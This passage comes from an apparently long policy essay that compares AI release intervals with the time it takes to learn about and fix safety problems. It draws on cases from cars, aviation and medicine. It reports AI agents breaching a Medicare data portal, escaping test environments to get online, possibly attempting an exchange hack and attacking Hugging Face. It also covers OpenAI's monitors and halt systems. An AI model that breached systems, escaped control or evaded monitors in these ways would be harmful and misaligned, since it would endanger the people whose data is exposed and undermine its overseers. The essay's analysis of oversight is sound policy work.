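Verizon's figures describe 2025 and predate the newest AI models, according to its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* dates the change to the release of Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos.

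AI has had a large effect on the discovery of flaws. In May the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for a wave of patches that would clear up decades of neglected faults, in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026). By November its chief executive, Richard Horne, reported that big suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux figure overstates the danger, because the project gives a vulnerability number to almost any bug that might affect security.

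Finding more flaws should make software safer in the long run, but each fix adds to a backlog of patches that was already growing faster than organisations could clear it. The people who check flaw reports are struggling too. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes bounty programmes that paid outsiders for reporting flaws but shut because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed them. One was for cURL, a data-transfer tool built into a vast range of products.

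The attackers' side changed later. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI caused breaches. When Horne spoke on 3 November, his agency had seen no rise in exploitation to match the new discoveries. Three weeks later it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the agents were mostly finding old weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys, rather than using newly discovered flaws. They did this much faster and more cheaply than people could, and they kept trying.

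The NCSC added that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. That is probably true, though it covers only the attacks somebody noticed, and current tools are noisy and easy to detect. But good practice includes installing patches, and organisations fully fixed only a quarter of the flaws they knew attackers were using. Similarly, seat belts could have saved many more people in the early 1980s, but few wore them.

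On 1 December the NCSC strengthened its advice again, telling organisations to patch within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet. Two AI models had solved the hardest test network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no deliberately planted flaws, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Few organisations can patch within hours, given that most cases are still open after a week. Connecting fewer systems is easier for many of them, and it also gives some protection against zero-days because it doesn't depend on a patch.

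## AI release intervals set against the safety learning loop

A security patch repairs a program that otherwise stays much the same, but the developers of large AI models replace the whole product several times a year. If the harms change along with the product, a remedy can arrive after the model it was meant for has been replaced.

### About ten weeks between flagships

Most of the dates below come from the *Changelog* (2026) of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the *Release notes* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes Claude. The table counts only flagships, meaning general-purpose models that the developer offered as its most capable.

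| OpenAI | Days since the last | Anthropic | Days since the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | – | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1, 13 November 2025 | 98 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 28 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | 84 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 49 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 42 |
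| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July 2026 | 77 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 56 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | 75 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | 69 |

Three of the dates come from other pages. OpenAI published *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) a day before outside developers got the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) linked to OpenAI's announcement on 17 November.

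The median interval is 75 days for OpenAI and 70 for Anthropic. Pooling all fourteen intervals gives about 72 days, or roughly ten weeks.

What counts as a flagship is partly a judgement. The table leaves out models built mainly for coding and the cheaper lines, including Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic marketed those two as close to the Fable models, or equal to them on most work, at a lower price. Counting those two would cut Anthropic's median to 45 days. One could also argue that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are only minor updates to GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra came out 392 days, or about 13 months, after GPT-5.

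### How much changes in ten weeks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of how fast they improve. The measure, called the time horizon, is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model is predicted to complete half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Models usually finish them much faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

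METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, cites a doubling time of about seven months for the frontier time horizon from 2019 to 2025, but its revised figures give about 4.3 months since 2023. At that rate, the horizon grows by nearly half between flagship releases, and eightfold in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

The 4.3-month figure is much less certain than it looks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* does not take Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours, as of February 2026, literally for this reason. Its author had forecast about 24 hours by the end of the year, and the model had reached half of that with ten months left.

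In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a measurement. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and can't cover every one, so even this fairly simple evidence comes out late or not at all.

### Generations per loop

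Calendar time is a poor way to compare airbags with chatbots, because cars and chatbots change at such different speeds. A better comparison divides one clock by the other:

generations per loop = length of the safety learning loop / interval between product generations

For airbags, the loop took 29 years, from the federal notice in 1969 to the last deadline in 1998. Carmakers redesign a model about every five years, so a car model would have gone through nearly six redesigns before the rule fully applied.

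There are few AI safety learning loops to measure, because few AI harms have led to a legal requirement. The clearest example is self-harm among teenagers who use chatbots.

### Teenagers, chatbots and self-harm

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. A 13-year-old girl in Colorado had died in November 2023, but her death became widely known only when her family sued nearly two years later. February 2024 is therefore the date of the earliest case that soon became known outside the family, rather than of the first death. The 1952 starting date for the airbag is limited in the same way.

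In August 2025, the parents of a California 16-year-old who had died that April sued OpenAI. The same day, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This is close to a textbook case of recognizing a hazard, because the company identified a cause that engineers can address.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The estimate doesn't cover what happens to them afterwards. Many would have been in distress even without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. There is no equivalent of the federal census of fatal crashes to connect deaths with chatbot use, so researchers can't do the kind of analysis that settled the airbag question.

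The product changes came quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 3 October 2025 that trained GPT-5 Instant, the fast everyday model, to recognise signs of distress and point people to crisis services. OpenAI had introduced parental controls a few days earlier and was also routing sensitive messages to its slower reasoning models. In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Character.AI went further and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November.

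Laws followed in New York, effective November 2025, and in California, effective 1 January 2026. California's law requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine.

Lawsuits against OpenAI have continued, with Florida suing in June 2026 and eight more state attorneys general following on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says its protections for different ages lead the industry. No court has decided who is right, and a chatbot's part in any one death is hard to establish.

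The table shows how many flagship models OpenAI released during each stage. The models counted for the period before GPT-5 are GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3. The stages overlap, so the numbers don't add up to a total.

| Stage | Start and end | Months | OpenAI flagships released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Florida death, February 2024, to Garcia's suit, October 2024 | 8 | 1 |
| Evidence | Garcia's suit to OpenAI's estimate, October 2025 | 12 | 4 |
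| Remedy | First suit against OpenAI, August 2025, to its principles for teenagers, December 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| Mandate | Garcia's suit to California's law in force, January 2026 | 14 | 6 |
| Uptake | California's law to the attorneys general's suits, October 2026 | 9, not finished | 4 |

Character.AI built its own models, so in the first row OpenAI's releases serve only as a clock.

A state law took effect 14 months after Garcia's suit, and six flagship models were released in that time. The airbag took about as many product generations but about 25 times as long. This is the most favorable way to measure the AI delay, because only two states had laws and nobody had shown that the required measures work. Between the Florida death and the suits of October 2026, almost 32 months passed and eleven flagship models were released, and the safety learning loop was still incomplete.

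Counting only GPT-5 and GPT-6 as new generations reverses the comparison, because the loop has then spanned two generations so far, fewer than the airbag's six. That count would be fairer if the releases in between had changed little that matters for safety. METR's figures suggest that the length of tasks a model can do changed a lot across those releases, but nobody has published a comparable series on how chatbots talk to unhappy teenagers.

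### A breach in June, a notification in September

Recognition can also be delayed because nobody has told the people who could act. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

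That is a delay of two to four months, depending on the exact dates. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the meantime, and GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. By comparison, Waymo had its school-bus fix on every car within eight weeks of the first known case. European data-protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator. Even a one-month delay would take up much of a ten-week release interval before anyone outside the company could start examining the evidence.

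### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious mandate so far, and its timetable is closer to the airbag rule's than to that of California's law. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, when OpenAI's newest large language model was GPT-3. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 postpone the most demanding stages.

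| Rules | Original start | After the postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | – |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | – |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in products already regulated for safety, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The postponement happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready, a problem that also delayed the ADS-B In mandate for aircraft. The 16 extra months for high-risk uses equal nearly seven release intervals. The new date is six years and seven months after the first proposal.

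The high-risk rules should stay fairly relevant despite the delay, because they apply to uses. Software that sorts job applicants can discriminate whichever model it runs on. The duties for general-purpose models are more likely to become outdated. Negotiators added them while the bill was going through, after ChatGPT had drawn attention to such models. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold chosen when few models were that large. The Commission can change the number, but someone has to keep checking whether it is out of date.

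### Whether a lesson outlasts the model

Cars with old faults stay on the road for decades, but a provider can remove a hosted model much sooner. The removal dates below are from OpenAI.

| Model | Released | Removed from ChatGPT | Months in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | February 2026 | 21 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 |
| o3 | April 2025 | August 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 |
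| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | March 2026 | 4 |

The first suit against OpenAI involved GPT-4o. By the time the eight attorneys general sued, that model had been gone from ChatGPT for eight months, so an order to repair it would have protected no ChatGPT users. The distress update of October 2025 has the same weakness if seen as a repair to one model, because OpenAI withdrew the updated model, GPT-5 Instant, 133 days later.

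The mismatch between release intervals and the safety learning loop matters only if the hazard is specific to one model. If every model that talks fluently, answers at any hour and tends to agree with the user poses the same risk to a lonely teenager, then a training method, test set or rule about minors developed for one model carries over to the next. The evidence here suggests that the hazard persists across models. OpenAI was still clarifying its principles for teenagers in August 2026, a year and several flagship models after the first suit against it, and the complaints of October 2026 are much like those of 2024.

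Safeguards outside the model carry over most easily from one release to the next. The router is one example. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes another, in which separate checks flag many questions about cybersecurity and biology and send them to a less capable model. Such safeguards still need retesting with each release, but nobody has to reinvent them.

Cybersecurity is the best example of a hazard that changes between releases. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed in its "critical" cyber category, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Such a model might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. GPT-5.6, released eight weeks earlier, had not reached that level, so a remedy designed for it might well have been too weak for Astra.

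OpenAI slowed the release of Astra to add safety testing, and gave the model first to a limited set of organisations. Evidence of hazards and remedies for them therefore came before general use, which carmakers rarely managed. This approach works only for hazards that somebody thought to test for. The public learned through a lawsuit that safeguards weakened in long conversations.

Hosted services can also close the loop very fast, whereas no carmaker could take every car of a new model off the road overnight. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had found an increase in flagged content. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launch and restored it on 1 July. In the o4-mini case a warning signal rose within days, which did not happen in the self-harm case.

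Removing a model also has limits. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but brought it back for paying users within days because many of them were attached to it. When OpenAI withdrew a model from ChatGPT in February 2026, the model remained available through the interface that other companies use to build products, so some of those products could keep using it. A model whose weights anyone can download, like the two that OpenAI released in August 2025, cannot be shut off centrally, so copies can stay in use after a hazard is found, as unpatched computers did before WannaCry infected them.

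### Whether releases are the right clock

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that release dates are the wrong thing to measure. They see AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. Building useful products takes longer than inventing the methods behind them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work takes longest. In their view, benefits and harms come mainly from use, so if use spreads over decades, institutions have decades to learn, however often developers release new systems.

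Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence for slow adoption. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before their effect on productivity became visible, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and their work around them. They also looked at about 50 systems that predict how individuals will behave, such as tools for estimating criminal risk, and found that most still use decades-old statistical techniques. Safety is one reason adoption is slow, because hospitals hesitate to buy new tools after a few failures. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, partly because it had learned from prescriptions that doctors wrote once they already suspected sepsis.

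They are also sceptical of user numbers, because software can be made available to everyone in a day without people relying on it. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

Some AI harms need very little adoption. A teenager can confide in a chatbot without the kind of redesign a factory may need before it can use a new technology. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and 800 million two years later, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's total at 1.2 billion. Neither airbags nor seat belts spread that fast. Hours of use still matter, but a harm that affects a small fraction of a billion people can be large even if the average user spends only a few minutes a day.

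Central hosting also lets a new model reach people who already have an account without any action on their part. GPT-5 became the default for all logged-in users when it was released in ChatGPT. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1, existing conversations with it continued automatically on a newer model. In the protection formula used for seat belts, the share of cars fitted corresponds here to the share of users on the new model. That share changes almost at once, whether the model brings new faults or new fixes.

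The time between flagship releases is still an imperfect measure of how often the typical user's model changes, because the newest model often goes only to paying customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was not available to free accounts at launch. But smaller models change too, and OpenAI's changelog lists five versions of the everyday chat model between May and October 2026, most of them without a new name.

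Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about hospitals, courts and other places where an organisation has to decide to use a system and a regulator may have to approve it. The relevant interval there is the time between purchases, which leaves years to learn about hazards, so slowing releases would change little. It would matter more for chatbots, where a release reaches millions of people directly. For agents such as the one that entered the Medicare portal, the number of users is a poor guide to how many people are at risk, because the people whose records are exposed may never have used AI.

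## What shortening each stage would require

Companies and regulators have occasionally finished most of a safety learning loop in weeks. In late September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller, laced with cyanide. Investigators traced the deaths to the capsules within about a day, and the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, recalled some 31 million bottles within a week. On 5 November, 37 days after the first deaths, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule requiring tamper-resistant packaging for many non-prescription medicines.

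Each stage was short for a different reason. Nobody doubted the cause. Foil seals and shrink bands already existed and cost a few cents a package. Manufacturers preferred one federal rule to different rules in every city, and shoppers got the protection without doing anything. But in 1986 a woman in New York State died from poisoned Tylenol capsules despite the seals, and the company stopped selling the drug in capsules over the counter.

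Few hazards are this convenient. For most of them, somebody has to create these conditions before the harm occurs.

### Recognition: reporting near misses

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have had a confidential way to report near misses since 1976. The FAA had started its own programme a year earlier, after a crash near Dulles, but few pilots wanted to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details, then warn the FAA and the airlines about the hazards they find. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

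The system costs a few million dollars a year, and the FAA waives some penalties. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how common a hazard is. Reports save time only if somebody is required to act on them. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters near Reagan National Airport for years before the collision of January 2025, but the helicopter route stayed where it was.

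AI developers learn about most near misses from their own monitoring, so how quickly outsiders recognize a hazard depends on what the developers choose to publish. OpenAI has become faster at disclosing incidents. Australia's government did not hear about the June Medicare breach until September, but when another agent got onto the internet without permission on 20 September, OpenAI published a report five days later. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, cautions that the problem may have been more extensive. Transluce, an independent research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend.

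Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI has generally required developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. That deadline would have saved at least six weeks in a case like the Medicare one, if the case qualified as a critical safety incident. But the law defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so most near misses don't qualify. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends government reporting systems and whistleblower protection.

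A body like NASA's could let an engineer at one company warn the others without exposing the company or losing their job, which neither the law nor voluntary disclosure does. It would have to be careful about what it published. A detailed account of how an agent escaped its test environment would help other developers, but it would also help anyone who wanted to repeat the escape, much as a patch shows attackers where the flaw was.

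### Evidence: small releases and a lower standard of proof

Testing before release is the quickest way to get evidence, because nobody outside the company has to be harmed first. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer for a new flagship.

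For hazards that nobody thought to test for, a developer can release a model to a few users first. Suppose a new model seriously harms one user in a million each week. The chance of seeing at least one case among *n* users in a week is:

chance = 1 − e^(−*n*/1,000,000)

This reaches 95 percent at about 3 million users, or 0.25 percent of the 1.2 billion people who use OpenAI's products each week. GM's airbag fleet would have needed decades to produce useful data on deaths, so a chatbot company has a large advantage.

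The advantage of a staged rollout depends on somebody recognizing the case. An ordinary-looking conversation may be the only trace of the harm, and a harm that builds up over months of use won't appear in the first week. A single case also rarely proves that the model caused the harm. The first stage has to last long enough for problems to appear, and Waymo's staged rollout in 2025 was too quick to catch its school-bus fault.

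Acting on weaker evidence saves the most time, but regulators have found this hard. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after faulty sensor data led the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. That December the FAA estimated internally that, without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, 135 days after the first crash and after most other countries had grounded it.

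The analysis spread the fifteen crashes over some 4,800 aircraft and several decades, so the total was a less overwhelming reason to act than it sounds. For the 350 or so aircraft then in service, the analysis implied only about a 1 percent chance of a crash in those four months. But it also assumed that nearly all crews would respond correctly, even though one crew had just failed to.

Halting is justified when the probability that the hazard is real exceeds *C*/*H*, where *C* is the cost of the halt and *H* is the value of the harm it would prevent if the hazard is real. For example, if stopping a training run for a day costs $1 million and a real fault could do $50 million of damage that day, a probability above 2 percent justifies stopping. The threshold is low because a halt can end as soon as the alarm proves false. But a halt can also continue after the doubt that prompted it is resolved.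 The Boeing 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months, and Boeing put its direct costs at about $20 billion.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors the company's most capable models during training and testing and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

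### Remedy: a halt system and something to go back to

The incident of 20 September tested these procedures a month after OpenAI announced them. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first reached an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and roughly two and a half hours passed before staff shut it down manually.

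According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company has since built a central system that connects every job in which a model produces output on its research computers. The system stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also stops if the system fails. The system removes nearly all the delay after a decision, but detecting the problem and deciding what to do could still take an hour under OpenAI's August targets, which allow 30 minutes to issue an alert and 30 more to judge it.

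Control Room covers research, not the versions of a model that customers use, which are harder to stop. Stan summarises the doubts of experts, who point out that large models run in data centres around the world, that engineers designed these data centres to have no single point of failure, and that the developer may not control all of them.

After a halt, a company needs a way to resume safely. OpenAI stopped its most capable models until it had fixed the gap in its network controls and testers had attacked the system again. The pause, its second in three months, lasted until 1 October. The safeguards added during the first had not prevented the new escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards at each stage from research to public release.

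If a model already on sale proves hazardous, its developer can go back to the previous version. This works if the fault is new, as when an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users too much and OpenAI restored the earlier version within days. It doesn't help if the older model has the same hazard, as seems true of the risks to lonely teenagers. The developer also has to pay to keep the old model running and tested.

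The other remedy a company can prepare in advance is a limit on access, like the restrictions that kept Waymo's taxis off flood-prone roads. A chatbot developer can prepare to switch off one ability, such as running code or remembering past conversations, without withdrawing the model.

### Mandate: emergency powers and agreed triggers

Writing a rule after the harm has appeared usually takes years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares this pace with AI's, likening political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

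Standing emergency powers avoid most of this delay. The FAA can ground an aircraft type at once, and the FDA issued its packaging rule without the usual round of public comment. But the FAA had the same power in November 2018 as in March 2019, and it had no agreed point at which it had to use that power.

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Senator Rand Paul blocked in September, would leave the switch with the companies. Also in September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

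Giving one official the power to act is the fastest option and the easiest to abuse. A single phone call from Nixon's aide was enough to get the airbag requirement suspended. A company that decides when to shut down its own systems knows them better, but it loses money whenever it shuts them down.

Triggers agreed beforehand make either arrangement more reliable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that developers' policies share. These conditions commit a company to stop if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), its policy committed it to pause at that point, and it stopped one kind of training for two weeks.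 The company said the new safeguards it announced afterwards were not a direct reaction to the July incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, but that the incident had made them more urgent.

OpenAI wrote the trigger, decided whether the trigger had been met, and can rewrite it. The trigger also did not bind anyone else. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, citing a 186-page risk report.

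The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), on 29 September 2026 it published an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

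Reuters reported on 3 December that the signatories must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors should therefore be in place a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Going from signature to standards in 124 days is far faster than any mandate for cars, but it is still about 1.7 times the usual interval between flagship models. These deadlines do not oblige anyone to stop a dangerous model, although the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

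### Uptake: protection that is on by default

A protective default covers people who take no action. In 2021 Google switched on two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, for more than 150 million accounts whose owners had not requested it. The company later reported that break-ins to those accounts had fallen by half. Years of advice had persuaded far fewer people to turn the feature on.

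Parental controls for chatbots work more like the seat belts of the 1970s, because they protect only children whose parents set them up. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would apply its rules for teenagers whenever it couldn't tell whether a user was an adult, and that adults could prove their age to remove the limits. This approach protects teenagers whose parents have never heard of the controls, but if the system wrongly classed 1 percent of a billion adult users as teenagers, ten million people would have to prove their age or put up with the restrictions.

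Defaults also have to be tolerable, as the ignition interlock showed. OpenAI chose a milder default when it redeployed a model that works unsupervised for long periods. A monitor reviews the whole session and pauses it if the model seems to be getting around a limit the user set. The user can then look at what happened and let the work continue. If false alarms are frequent, people will probably learn to click through them, as drivers ignored the seat-belt buzzer.

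### Slowing the releases

Developers could also lengthen the interval between models so that the loop has more time to run. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In June, Anthropic had asked developers to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*).

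Amodei called for a slowdown in September and outlined legislation in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asks for mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. He also wants speed limits on AI that improves itself. Under his proposal, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

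Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also postponed the first phase of training its next model from November to January. The table compares waits of 14, 60 and 90 days with how long some tasks in a safety learning loop have taken.

| Task | Example | Time taken | Shortest wait that covers it |
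|---|---|---|---|
| Measure what a new model can do | METR's evaluations | 1 to 2 weeks | 14 days |
| Write an emergency rule | Medicine packaging, 1982 | 37 days | 60 days |
| Find and repair a fault | Waymo's school-bus fix, 2025 | 8 weeks | 60 days |
| Notify the people affected | Medicare portal breach, 2026 | 2 to 4 months | 90 days, if any |
| Act on a first disaster | Grounding of the 737 MAX | 135 days | None |
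| Pass a law and bring it into force | California's chatbot law | 14 months | None |

Most of the cases in the table were fast, so it makes the waits look more adequate than they would usually be. A wait of 60 to 90 days could cover testing and a quick repair, but it is far too short for harm to appear among the public and for legislatures to respond. It would also apply only to a company's use of the model in its own research and would not by itself delay a public release, so it might do little for teenagers who use chatbots.

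The wait would also slow development by less than its length suggests. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds the wait to an existing model of how AI research might speed up once AI does most of the work. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on a speculative forecast, but the reason behind them is sound. Both delays are shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

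In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days almost worthless. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop the car, not just slow down. Whether he is right depends on how close the edge is, which nobody knows. The 14 days can be defended as a trial of the procedure and as the time an outside evaluator needs for a first look.

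Critics on the other side suspect Amodei's motives. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic, although Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed his September call. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would gain most from the proposed rules.

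The charge of self-interest is somewhat convincing for mandatory audits and assessments, whose roughly fixed cost hurts small companies more. It is less convincing for the wait, which restrains whoever is ahead and gives rivals time to catch up. Airbags saved lives even though insurers also stood to gain from them. The proposer's interest is a good reason to have someone else write the details, such as which models count as frontier models.

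### Hasty fixes and lost benefits

Deploying countermeasures quickly has caused harm. In 1976 American officials feared a swine flu pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare paralysing illness in roughly one recipient in 100,000. Other protective measures have also done damage, including airbags that killed children and the CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers.

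In all three cases, the fix added something new to people's bodies, cars or computers. A halt mostly returns things to how they were, so it needs less testing than a fix. It can still hurt those who depend on the product, such as a hospital that uses a model to read scans. A sensible approach is to halt quickly and release the fix in stages.

Delay also forfeits benefits. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra, whose formula for test miles appeared earlier, and her RAND colleague David Groves argued that driverless cars should go on the road as soon as they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, because many people would die while waiting for nearly perfect ones. If every American car were 10 percent safer, about 3,700 fewer people would die each year at the 2025 death toll. By the same arithmetic as for the airbag mandate, each year of delay would eventually result in about that many additional deaths.

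The argument also applies to AI. If AI speeds up the search for treatments, a 126-day delay means some patients die who would have lived. Amodei, who started out as a biologist hoping to cure diseases, accepts that the benefits are large.

But the argument for driverless cars depends on the cars already being somewhat safer than people, and on any faults doing limited damage before somebody corrects them. Waymo's record supports the first condition for injury crashes. Nobody has comparable figures for the most capable AI models, and OpenAI's agents attacked real organisations during tests. The value of a wait therefore depends on how people use the time. Sixty days of outside testing could find a fault before it reaches a billion users, but leaving the model unused for that long would only postpone the benefits.

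### When nobody can recall the model

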